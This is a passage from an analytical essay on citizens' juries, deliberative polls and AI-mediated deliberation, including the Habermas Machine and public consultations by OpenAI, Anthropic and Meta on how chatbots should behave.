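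The comparison is a little rough. The question on the last ballot was whether the law "should be changed", and its middle answers had different labels from the survey's. With 28 people, two or three changes of mind also make a visible difference. But the figures are no evidence that discussion brought the two sides together.

The second survey, in the autumn, questioned 2,011 other people and found 70 percent in favor, compared with 69 percent in the first, so public opinion had barely changed while the jury was meeting. This comparison is less useful than a control group because nobody answered both surveys, so it can't show how much individuals waver. Still, a jury of 28 and an online questionnaire designed to take 10 to 15 minutes produced almost the same overall result. A survey would have been enough for a convener who only wanted to know what share of the English public supports a change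 in the law.

The jury and the public differed more on the details. In the second survey, 70 percent would limit assisted dying to people with six months to live. The jurors disagreed about any such limit, partly because some thought doctors could not predict well enough when a patient would die. One juror's mother had died seven days after doctors gave her a year. This difference looks like the effect of information, since people who know how uncertain such predictions are may well trust a six-month rule less.

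Jurors also failed to agree on whether to include children or people who live outside England, so the organizers put both questions to the public. Fifty-seven percent would allow assisted dying for under-18s with a terminal condition. Fifty-one percent would allow it for non-residents with a terminal condition who paid for the service, and 39 percent were against. The public was as divided as the jury, but the jurors had explained their views. Some thought that paying visitors would bring money to the health service, and others did not want people to travel to England to die.

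Leah Holmes Consulting's *Evaluation of a Citizens’ Jury and survey process* (2025) found that some jurors changed their minds and then changed back. One juror who leaned toward legalization began to doubt it after hearing from patients, because she had not considered that disabled people might feel that others thought their lives worthless. This is how persuasion by reasons ought to work, but the account comes from an interview, and Hopkins and colleagues did not track when jurors changed their minds or which evidence they were responding to.

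### Recruits, witnesses and ballots

Critics of assemblies often begin by questioning who accepts the invitation. The organizers of the English jury sent letters to 7,000 households, and 147 people replied, about 2 percent. They paid each juror £440 and lent computers to those who needed them, so that fewer people would stay away for lack of money or equipment. Unlike the Irish organizers, they also considered people's opinions on assisted dying when selecting jurors. This addresses the most obvious bias, that supporters might be keener to reply.

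Selecting jurors by opinion can't correct for differences in temperament. Among people who somewhat disagree with assisted dying, those willing to discuss it for 24 hours are probably more open to persuasion than those who threw away the invitation. Any change of opinion in the jury may therefore be larger than the same discussion would produce in the public.

Dropouts caused another problem. The organizers had recruited two people whose disabilities limited them a lot, but neither was among the 28 who voted. Their absence matters because much of the argument is about whether a change in the law would endanger disabled people. The two might not have voted no, though, since disabled people in the surveys were more likely than others to support a change.

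Critics also object to the choice of witnesses. In *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, SPUC, a British anti-abortion group, points out that the Irish assembly heard experts from BPAS, a charity that provides abortions, and from the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights. The assembly also heard from campaigners on both sides. But members may give more weight to someone introduced as an expert than to a campaigner, so equal numbers of campaigners would not fully answer the complaint.

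In England, Care Not Killing (2024), which campaigns against assisted dying, objected to the project's funding source and to the fact that the Nuffield Council's director had once run Compassion in Dying, a charity linked to a group that campaigns for assisted dying. The organizers say that the funder had no influence over the project, that advisers with differing views checked the evidence, and that advocates always spoke in pairs, one for a change in the law and one against. The evaluator attended every session and concluded that the project had been balanced. However, the Council had commissioned her, and her report, which calls the project "outstanding", is unlikely to satisfy Care Not Killing. The change from the jurors' starting views may be better evidence of balance, because opposition to assisted dying grew, and a program strongly slanted in favor of it should have reduced that opposition.

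Ballot wording deserves more attention than it has received. In Ireland, members agreed on the issues and the exact wording before they voted, according to the Citizens' Assembly (2017). This protects well against a convener who wants a particular answer. But the ballot changed several times on the last weekend, which delayed the vote and left members little time to think about the final version.

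The English jury's ballot on what a new law should contain is harder to interpret. Each juror had five votes for things to include and five for things to exclude, and could put several on the same item. "People who are allowed to have an assisted death should have a terminal condition" received 22 votes to include and none to exclude, but some jurors may have voted for it more than once. "There should be safeguards in place for vulnerable people" received only six votes, although every juror was concerned about safeguards. Presumably most saw no need to use a vote on it.

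Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the jury did not want assisted dying in any other circumstances, such as intolerable suffering without a terminal illness. But that item received nine votes to include and none to exclude. Jurors gave it a lower priority, but the ballot doesn't show that they rejected it. A yes-or-no vote by each juror on each item would have shown whether they did.

### Settling a split by changing the question

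All three groups moved from a question of principle to questions about grounds, limits and safeguards, on which they agreed more. Whether this counts as agreement through reasons depends on why members accepted these conditions.

Legal safeguards can give some opponents of assisted dying a reason to support it, such as those who object only because greedy relatives might pressure the patient. In England, the number of jurors opposed rose from five to seven as they worked out the safeguards, which suggests that this did not happen often. Some jurors thought existing protections for vulnerable people were failing and saw no reason to expect better ones.

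Members who oppose a change can also vote for a condition that would limit it. One English juror said he was against euthanasia, but that if it became legal he would want it restricted to terminal illness so that it could not spread. He could vote for the restriction without changing his mind because the ballot began "If the law is changed". In the totals, his vote looks the same as that of a supporter who thinks the restriction is right. If a convener reported that the jury agreed on terminal illness, that agreement would cover only the limit, which both sides could accept for different reasons.

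In Ireland, the graded ballot probably revealed agreement that already existed. Irish law already allowed abortion to save a woman's life before the assembly met, and the 2016 poll found that most voters accepted a few further grounds. People who seem completely opposed on a yes-or-no question often agree about the clearest cases. A convener can find this agreement without a discussion by sending out a questionnaire that lists the cases one by one.

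Participants agreed most widely on matters that neither side disputed. The Irish assembly made five additional recommendations, including better sex education and counseling. The French convention made 67 proposals on care for the dying. In England, 25 jurors liked the idea of more money for palliative care, three could live with it and nobody disliked it. This agreement was sincere and may be useful to a government. But it is not evidence that deliberation brings people together, because 97 percent of the public wanted the same thing in the second survey without having deliberated.

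Deliberation seems to have helped more with framing the questions than with answering them. The English jurors identified the points on which a law could differ, and the organizers turned these into scenarios for the second survey, of 2,011 people. Deliberating first and then polling would also work for the hidden diagnosis. If jurors proposed that the assistant openly decline to discuss the father's health, the convener could ask people who had not met the jurors to rate that proposal as well as answer the original question.

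## How facilitators and organizers shape the outcome

When a panel deliberates, someone has to write the briefing, call on speakers and decide when to end the discussion. These choices can change the verdict even if the person making them is trying to be fair.

### Small choices that move a panel

Suppose the twelve panelists have an hour to discuss the hidden diagnosis, which is five minutes each if they share the time equally. If the retired judge and two others take 40 minutes, the remaining nine have about two minutes each, and the one who knows that the disease is hereditary may never mention it.

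The facilitator's agenda can decide the outcome even if no one changes their mind. Suppose five of twelve panelists want the assistant to tell the daughter, and four want it to keep the secret. Both groups' second choice is for the assistant to openly decline to discuss the man's health. The other three rank declining first and secrecy second. If the facilitator offers only secrecy and telling, secrecy wins by 7 to 5. If she offers all three options and counts first choices, telling wins with five votes. If she has the panel compare the options two at a time, declining beats secrecy by 8 to 4 and telling by 7 to 5.

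A slanted briefing is harder to notice because every group usually gets the same one. If the text describes several neglected daughters and no betrayed fathers, two separate panels may both favor telling, and the convener may wrongly conclude from their agreement that the result is reliable.

How a facilitator summarizes the discussion also matters. If the panel is split 7 to 5 halfway through, the facilitator might truthfully say either that most people put the father's wishes first or that the panel is almost evenly divided. The five who disagree would learn that they are outnumbered only from the first summary.

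Finally, the organizers decide whether to ask for agreement. The mock juries described earlier suggest that doing so increases social pressure, but the evidence is mixed. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) describe a Finnish experiment on nuclear energy in which some groups voted by secret ballot and others had to write a common statement. Opinions changed about equally under both rules, and the groups that wrote a statement learned more. They also cite an experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, in which women had as much voice and influence as men when there were few women and the group had to be unanimous, or when there were many women and the majority decided. The best rule may therefore depend on the panel's makeup.

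### Moderators who take sides

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) measured how much a moderator's opinion matters by letting 107 Yale students choose the requirements for their own politics course. The students first chose either three short papers or one short and one long paper, then either a single final exam on the whole course or a midterm and a smaller final. They discussed each choice for 15 minutes in 24 small groups and voted by secret ballot. The majority's decision bound the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

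A graduate student moderated each group. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some moderators to stay neutral and others to read out three short statements in favor of one option. The non-neutral moderators could also nod or shake their heads, but could do nothing else to influence the group.

With a neutral moderator, 17 percent of students voted for the long paper, compared with about 38 percent when the moderator favored it and 3 percent when the moderator favored short papers. In the second discussion, 94 percent of students chose the midterm and smaller final when the moderator was neutral, compared with 74 percent when the moderator argued for the single exam. Moderators who backed the more popular option had little room to increase its support, and most estimates of their effect were not statistically significant.

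Some groups also had a rule that nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak once. In the first discussion, the rule raised the vote for the unpopular long paper by about 17 percentage points, whatever the moderator said. It made no detectable difference in the second, perhaps because so few students held the minority view.

The experiment can't show whether students deferred to the moderator or found her arguments convincing, because the scripts contained both an opinion and reasons for it. In one script, the moderator pointed out that three papers require three ideas, and that students could use the short paper as a draft of the long one. A student who changed her vote after hearing this may have had a good reason. But that would only partly reassure a convener, because the moderator chose which reasons the group heard.

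The results are also less certain than they look. Spada and Vreeland assigned scripts to whole groups but analyzed the 107 votes as if they were independent. If votes within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the 107 votes would carry only as much information as about 52 independent votes, by the formula for the effective number of judges. The gain for the long paper would then not be statistically significant by the usual standard in their simplest model, though it would be in one that accounts for students' first preferences.

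Moderators outside the university can be much less restrained. One of the researchers watched budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators shouted, interrupted people and warned that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects. A 2006 study by Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, cited by Spada and Vreeland, found that differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in groups' answers in a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe. Farrar and co-authors found no robust difference in opinions between groups with active moderators and groups with passive ones, but none of these moderators expressed a view. Active moderators may therefore do little harm if they keep their opinions to themselves.

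Moderators may also prefer agreement itself. Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators, who often train in conflict resolution and want participants to enjoy the day, could unintentionally discourage people from taking more extreme positions. If so, moderators are part of the reason deliberative polls rarely polarize opinion.

### When members must state a position

Baccaro and colleagues compared three discussion formats that differed only in the moderator's opening instructions. In 2012 they had 122 students in Geneva discuss whether foreigners who had lived there for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. Four groups used each format, and each group talked for about 75 minutes. In one format, members began by stating and justifying a position. In another, they began by only introducing themselves and were told not to take a position yet. In the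 third, they discussed relevant values and facts for about 40 minutes before taking a position. The moderators otherwise only managed requests to speak.

The table uses a scale from 0 to 10, where higher ratings mean more support for foreigners' rights. The column on the influence of the rest of the group shows how much further a member's opinion moved for each extra point in the other members' initial median rating.

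| Opening instruction | Average change, in either direction | Average net change | Influence of the rest of the group | Contributions with a relevant point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a position | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (not significant) | 91% |
| Reflect first | 1.2 | +0.1 | 0.5 (not significant) | 81% |
| Take no position yet | 1.8 | −1.4 | 1.1 | 81% |

Opinions changed most in the groups that began without positions, but these groups showed no measurable gain in knowledge and were the only ones where other members' initial views clearly influenced people. Baccaro and colleagues conclude that people had probably conformed. They see a possible trade-off between changing minds and discussing a question well. If so, a change of opinion doesn't prove that deliberation worked.

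But conformity can't be the whole explanation. Most members of every group began on the side of more rights, so moving toward the group's center shouldn't have lowered average support by 1.4 points. Those groups also heard hardly any explicit arguments against extending rights. With only four groups per format, one or two unusual discussions could have produced much of the result. The difference in group influence between the last two rows of the table could also be due to chance, even though one figure is statistically significant and the other is not.

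In the hidden diagnosis case, asking panelists to state their positions first would probably produce better arguments and less drifting, but it could also make the panelist who gave a 1 reluctant to back down in front of the others. The convener could instead collect private ratings with written reasons, then open the discussion with the reasons.

### Software that runs the meeting

Software can apply the same rules in every group, which removes one source of variation. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs video discussions for groups of about ten without a human moderator. Members join a queue to speak and have 45 seconds per turn. The platform prompts members who haven't spoken and steps in when someone is uncivil. It also leads the group through a list of proposals, each with initial arguments for and against, and polls members on whether they have covered both sides and are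 ready to move on. At the end, it helps them choose two questions for the experts.

Participants seem to like discussions moderated by software. Gelauff and colleagues (2023) found that participants rated them as highly as discussions with human moderators, for instance on whether the group had considered opposing arguments, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). But people can enjoy a discussion that has pushed them in one direction, so these ratings don't show whether the software was neutral.

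Organizers choose the proposals, their order and the opening arguments, even though the platform displays no opinion of its own. The time limit may also favor arguments that can be made quickly. In the case of a man with a hereditary disease whose daughter plans to have a child, a panelist can say in five seconds that he is an adult and the illness is his, but needs longer to explain how the disease bears on his daughter's plans.

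### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave software a much larger role. Their Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher and built mostly at Google DeepMind, writes a statement on behalf of a group whose members never talk to one another. If five of the panelists used it for the hidden diagnosis, it would work like this:

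1. Each panelist has five minutes to write down her opinion and reasons in private.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each panelist would rank the drafts, based on what she wrote.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. It uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time and prevents near-identical ones from splitting the vote.
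5. The panelists read several statements chosen in this way and rank them themselves. Each then writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The software writes revised statements in response to the critiques. The panelists rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up paper by Tessler and others, reports that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than the other parts of the system did.

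Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group served as mediator after some training, and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and they had no critique round, so the comparison covered only first drafts. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

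Group members preferred revised statements to first drafts in 64 to 68 percent of cases. The fact that the revisions came later doesn't fully explain this preference, because in a separate experiment groups still preferred statements based on their critiques to new statements written without the critiques.

### How much closer did people get?

Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A 3 to 2 split gives a margin of 20 points, and a 4 to 1 split gives 60. Across three sets of groups, the margin rose by about eight points on average. If one person changing sides in a group of five adds 40 points, that is roughly one net change for every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

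Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without receiving group statements, and their groups did not become less divided. The convergence therefore did not come simply from reading other people's reasons or answering twice. The machine may have helped by combining the reasons into a position that members could see themselves holding. But members can also learn roughly where the group stands from a text labeled as its statement, much as they do from a median in Delphi.

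Tessler and colleagues tested a version of this second explanation. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not shift further toward the majority, which suggests that members weren't just following the majority. Convergence was also similar in the rounds where members had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than having a machine run it.

The minority had more influence on the statements than on the vote. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average. By a measure based on the wording of opinions and statements, they carried 29 percent of the weight in first drafts and 36 percent in revised statements. Yet the majority gained members in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and the minority in only 20 to 26 percent. A convener who read only the final statement might think the panel had moved toward the minority when it had moved toward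 the majority.

The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions with 200 people, chosen to be representative of the British population. On five of nine questions, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, but they looked for differences between groups, so they would have missed a slant common to all groups.

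### Objections to the machine

The most practical objection is that the voting rule, the Schulze method, favors majorities, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out. If seven panelists slightly prefer one statement to another and the other five find it unacceptable, the seven still get their way. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities received extra weight on average, but this does not protect the minority in a particular group. *Finding Common Ground* proposes choosing statements by a standard that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most.

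Other critics object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion organized around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of training data, voting rule and goal each build in a view of what deliberation is for. A convener who wants to know why her panel is split could reasonably ask the software for the best statement of each side instead of a consensus statement.

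The members' isolation is another concern. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that with private mediation, participants lose nonverbal cues and the chance to get to know one another, although they also avoid the embarrassment of disagreeing in person. *Habermolt* (2026) isolates people further by having AI representatives deliberate for them, because reading and writing take time. If the representatives agreed about the daughter, the convener would still have to find out whether the panelists themselves agreed.

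### Agreeing on words

A group can endorse a statement without agreeing on what to do. All twelve panelists might approve of the statement "The assistant should respect the father's wishes, take the daughter's concern seriously and encourage openness in the family." It doesn't specify how the assistant should answer when the daughter asks whether her father is ill. The seven panelists who favor secrecy and the five who favor telling her can all read it as support for their position.

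Software that looks for the most widely acceptable statement is likely to find bland or abstract wording. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that people with different views agree more easily on such statements than on concrete ones. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the Habermas Machine could produce short, empty statements if used with very large groups.

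Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think it fairly describes a "settled disagreement". Such a description can be valuable, as the French convention's report on the end of life showed. Tessler and colleagues also avoided mistaking endorsement for agreement by asking members separately about their own positions, before and after.

### Checking for a facilitator's influence

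The simplest way to check whether facilitators affect the outcome is to use several, assign them to groups at random and compare the results. Suppose two facilitators run four groups each. The first facilitator's groups end with mean ratings of 5.9, 6.1, 6.4 and 6.8, and the second's with 4.2, 4.6, 4.9 and 5.0. If the facilitators made no difference, all four of one facilitator's groups would end above all four of the other's only about 3 percent of the time. With two groups each, the chance would be 33 percent, so a convener with only a few groups can't learn much from this comparison.

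It also can't reveal a bias that the facilitators share. Spada and Vreeland recommend finding out moderators' own preferences beforehand, pairing moderators with opposing views where they have a lot at stake, and warning participants that a moderator might influence them. Finding out preferences takes little effort, since the convener only has to ask each facilitator to rate the hidden diagnosis before she meets the panel.

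The convener can publish the briefing, the agenda and any summaries read out during the discussion so that outsiders can look for a slant that affected every group. If she suspects that the briefing affects the outcome, she can write two versions and assign them to groups at random.

Facilitation software needs its own tests, because running the same program in 100 groups is like giving them all the same facilitator. Even a slight bias could matter, since ten-minute conversations with language models moved people's ratings by about a point in *DeliberationBench*. The convener can publish the model's instructions and all the draft statements, and let panelists correct the rankings the model predicted for them.

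She can also test the software before anyone meets. She could give it seven paragraphs in favor of secrecy and five in favor of telling, then reverse the numbers, with equally good reasons on each side. Over many runs, the statements it produces from the second set should lean toward telling about as much as those from the first lean toward secrecy. If both lean the same way, she should not use the software for this case.

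## Public-input exercises on how AI should behave

AI companies also convene moral panels. A company chooses the defaults for how its assistant answers questions, such as a daughter's question about her father's health, and those defaults apply to everyone who uses it. Several companies have asked members of the public what the defaults should be. Some collected judgments from people who never met, and others put people into small groups for a weekend.

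Most of the questions were milder than the hidden diagnosis case, but many concerned the same issues, such as what an assistant may keep from people and whose permission it needs.

### Ranking replies alone

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that compared the Spec with the judgments of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant worked alone through 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their ranking.

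To find out whether participants agreed with the Spec, which they never read, OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

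An average of 80 percent can hide a serious split. Suppose the twelve panelists rank four replies to the daughter: keep the secret, openly decline to discuss the man's health, suggest that she ask her father, and tell her. The model ranks telling her last. Seven panelists rank the replies as the model does, and the other five differ only in putting telling her first. Four replies make six pairs, and moving one reply from last place to first reverses three of them. If we count agreement by pairs, the seven agree with the model completely and the five agree half the time, so the average is 79 percent even though the panel is divided 7 to 5 over what the assistant should do.

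The model that did the ranking is another weak point. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preference data probably affects how it reads the Spec. Some of its agreement with people may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Researchers could test this by reversing a few of the Spec's rules and checking whether agreement falls as much as it should.

OpenAI used the participants' rankings and explanations to propose changes to the Spec. Sometimes a researcher read the responses and drafted a change, and a language model then checked whether participants' explanations supported it. In other cases a model also drafted the change. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant, though it says that asking them would be the only way to be sure. A second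 round of questionnaires, as in Delphi, would have let OpenAI ask them.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It also concedes that people judged replies in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that they need more context and more time to deliberate. Group discussion is one way to provide these, but a longer questionnaire could provide some of them too. OpenAI has published the data, so anyone can measure how divided participants were on each prompt.

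### Earlier exercises without a meeting

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. People could propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that had broad support in both of the main groups of voters, so a rule that divided the groups was unlikely to be included.

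This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it doesn't settle a split. If half the voters wanted the assistant to tell the daughter and half wanted it to keep the secret, neither rule would be included. The assistant would still have to respond when she asked, and its answer would depend on other rules or its earlier training.

Also in 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute, another non-profit, asked about 500 Americans to describe to a chatbot what they thought should matter when ChatGPT answers a difficult question, such as one about having an abortion. Participants then compared pairs of these values and said whether a person who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. The result is a "moral graph", in which a value ranks highly if many people consider it wiser than the alternatives.

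Comparing values in this way might resolve some splits that voting can't. A panelist who prefers secrecy could admit that "help the family talk to each other" is a wiser aim than her own, even if she would never have thought of it. But a value may seem wiser because the chatbot worded it better.

A survey can also handle factual disagreement by telling people which facts to assume. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 70.6 percent of people think AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately than humans. Someone who accepts that assumption and still says no isn't worried about mistakes. The convener could do the same with the hidden diagnosis by stating whether the disease is hereditary. That would stop panelists from picturing different diseases, without requiring them to meet.

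### Meta's forum on chatbots

Since 2022 Meta has worked with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, on a series of deliberative polls called Community Forums. The best documented was held in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. The figures given earlier for this poll, from Goyal and colleagues, are slightly lower because they include only people who submitted both surveys.

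The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 4,000 people in each of four countries. A third of them said they were interested in taking part, and the organizers assigned them to either the forum or the control group. Participants spent a weekend on 38 proposals about chatbots and rated most of the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

Chang and colleagues subtract the control group's change from the participants' change for 36 proposals in each country, which makes 144 comparisons.

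| Country | Invited people who took part | Controls who answered both surveys | Significant changes, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 31.7% | 76.7% | 7 |
| Germany | 40.0% | 81.1% | 8 |
| Spain | 44.0% | 77.7% | 11 |
| United States | 40.6% | 61.2% | 4 |
| All | 38.9% | 73.8% | 30 |

If the forum had no effect, we should expect about seven of the 144 comparisons to be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Thirty were, so the forum very probably changed some opinions. The American results are much weaker. If the proposals were independent, chance would produce four or more significant results out of 36 about 10 percent of the time.

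The next table shows five of the proposals. The second column gives the range of the four control groups' average ratings in the first survey. The other columns show the effect of the forum, with an asterisk for significant changes.

| Proposal | Controls' first ratings | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past chats, even if the user isn't told | 4.4 to 5.8 | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
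| Chatbots should use past chats if the user is told | 6.9 to 7.6 | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.90* | 0.00 |
| Chatbots should use past chats if the user is told and can see and delete them | 7.3 to 7.8 | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |
| People may use chatbots to help with their relationships, even if the other person doesn't know | 3.3 to 4.8 | −0.73* | 0.45* | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| People may do so only if the other person knows | 6.0 to 6.5 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

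The largest change in the forum was in Brazil, where support for using past chats without telling the user fell by 1.15 points. It also fell in the other three countries, and support for letting users see and delete their chats rose in all four.

Agreement between countries is stronger evidence than any single statistically significant result, because the organizers recruited the four samples separately. If the forum had no effect, there would be less than a 1 percent chance that even one of the 36 proposals would move significantly in the same direction in three countries. The results also do well on Dalkey's third test for value judgments, that similar groups should reach similar answers. But all four groups considered the same proposals, with the same arguments for and against, so a one-sided argument about privacy could have moved all of them.

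Discussion may not have caused all of the change either. Some people may have changed their minds because they tried a chatbot. The share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent between the two surveys, and the increases in the other countries were similar or smaller.

### When the control group moves

German participants' average rating of secret help with relationships fell by about 0.1 after discussion. The effect is +0.45 because the control group's rating fell more, by 0.57, so it would be misleading to read it as Germans becoming more tolerant of deceiving a partner or friend.

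The controls had no briefing or discussion, and with 144 comparisons some control groups will move a good deal by chance. If the German one did, the forum had almost no effect on this question. It is also possible, as the usual reading would have it, that German opinion was turning against the proposal and the forum stopped participants from turning with it.

The largest change in Germany has a similar problem. Support for having chatbots rely mainly on sources from the user's own country rose by 1.01 points relative to the control group, but only about half of that came from participants, whose support rose by about 0.5 points. The control group's support fell by about 0.5 points.

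Chang and colleagues write that the control group's main purpose is "to demonstrate" that changes after deliberation result from the event. A control group can also show that the event didn't cause the changes, so readers should look at each group's changes separately before deciding.

Chang and colleagues regard even unchanged opinions as considered judgments, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is reasonable for an individual who weighed the other side, but as a general rule it lets the organizers count any result as a success. On 114 of the 144 comparisons, the forum had no significant effect on average opinion, so a survey would probably have given a company much the same average.

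### Who turned up

Only 39 percent of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74 percent of the control group answered the second survey. Random assignment makes the two groups alike when the invitations go out, but they won't stay alike if different kinds of people drop out of each.

Subtracting the control group's change removes differences in where people start, but not differences in how their views would have changed without the forum. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who express interest are keen on technology, and the forum has no effect on anyone. The keen people read about chatbots all month and their support for some proposal rises by one point, while everyone else's stays the same.

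Of 100 people invited to the forum, all 30 keen people and nine others attend. Average support among the attendees rises by 0.77 points. Of 100 controls, 74 answer the second survey, including all 30 keen people, and average support among those 74 rises by 0.41 points. The forum had no effect, but comparing the two groups makes it appear to have raised support by 0.36 points.

Participants don't seem to have been a random selection of those invited. Before the forum, Brazilians who attended had rated the use of past chats without notice at 5.08, while the control group had rated it at 5.75. Perhaps people who cared about privacy were more willing to give up a weekend to attend. This gap doesn't explain the fall of 1.15 points in Brazil, since the two groups moved further apart, but people who already worry about privacy may also be easier to alarm.

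The organizers sent the second survey to everyone in the control group but only to the invitees who had attended. If they had sent it to every invitee, they could have compared all the invitees with the control group. That comparison would understate the effect of attending, because most invitees didn't attend, but it would preserve the benefit of random assignment for everyone who answered.

Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) note in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that attendance may be less reliable at online events because people can commit to them more easily. Surveys also lose participants. According to Serban, in *Deliberating AI in India*, only 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups of an Indian deliberative poll completed the second survey.

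### Averages and spread

Chang and colleagues compare only average ratings, which don't show whether participants ended up more or less divided. Goyal and colleagues report the spread of ratings for the same forum. It narrowed slightly more among participants than in the control group, typically by about 0.05 points if the standard deviation starts at 3. The narrowing varied widely by question. Variance fell by more than 10 percent on 45 percent of questions among participants, compared with 14 percent in the control group.

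These figures leave out anyone who had no opinion on a question in either survey. Among participants, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2 to 5.9 percent, while in the control group it barely changed. So the forum helped some people make up their minds, and the measure of spread doesn't include them.

Two of the authors, Gelauff and Goel, helped develop the platform that hosted the forum and also contributed to Chang and colleagues' report. To their credit, they published a result in which much of the apparent narrowing also occurred without deliberation.

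### What people thought before they met

The first ratings in the table above already show the forum's main finding, that people want consent. Before any discussion, the control groups in all four countries rated the use of past chats much higher if the user knew about it, and help with relationships much higher if the other person knew. The forum often strengthened this preference, but Meta could have learned of it from a survey.

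Later forums reached similar conclusions. In October 2024, around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users as well as answer questions. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses Fishkin's lab, reports that participants wanted agents to be open about what they did and preferred to choose actively what an agent remembered. They also found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a relationship if the other person knew about it.

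A forum in November 2025 involved more companies, with Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* listing Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favored agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to such uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to suit their culture, but to ask about it instead of guessing from location or language.

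Both accounts summarize these findings in words, without figures from before and after deliberation or from a control group. A company can therefore learn from them what participants wanted at the end, but not whether deliberation affected what they wanted.

Asking for approval also settles a split by changing the question. In the hidden-diagnosis case, the assistant could ask the father what it may say before replying to his daughter. Many panelists in both camps would probably accept this, since he keeps control and might decide to tell her. But he might also reply, "Tell her I'm fine." The assistant would then have to decide whether to deceive her, and the panel might be as divided about that as about the original case.

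The Collective Intelligence Project also joined this forum. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced the partnership and a new round on agents in the Global Dialogues, its own series of public consultations. If both exercises used the same questions, worded identically, the organizers could compare the answers of people who had deliberated with those of people who hadn't. The countries and recruitment methods would also have to match, or differences between the samples could look like effects of discussion.

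### Glasses that record

In the same month, Meta and the Stanford lab held forums in the United States and India on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can process and record what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the American forum gives the shares of the 319 participants who supported each proposal, opposed it or had no opinion.

| Proposal | Survey | Against | In the middle | For | No opinion |
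|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses should always process their surroundings and decide alone what to record | Before | 54.7% | 13.8% | 18.2% | 13.3% |
| | After | 72.7% | 7.4% | 16.0% | 3.9% |
| Glasses should work out what to record but ask first | Before | 29.4% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 14.9% |
| | After | 32.9% | 16.7% | 46.0% | 4.4% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | Before | 48.8% | 9.0% | 31.6% | 10.6% |
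| | After | 46.4% | 11.5% | 38.9% | 3.2% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | Before | 20.6% | 10.1% | 62.7% | 6.7% |
| | After | 8.5% | 9.4% | 80.4% | 1.7% |

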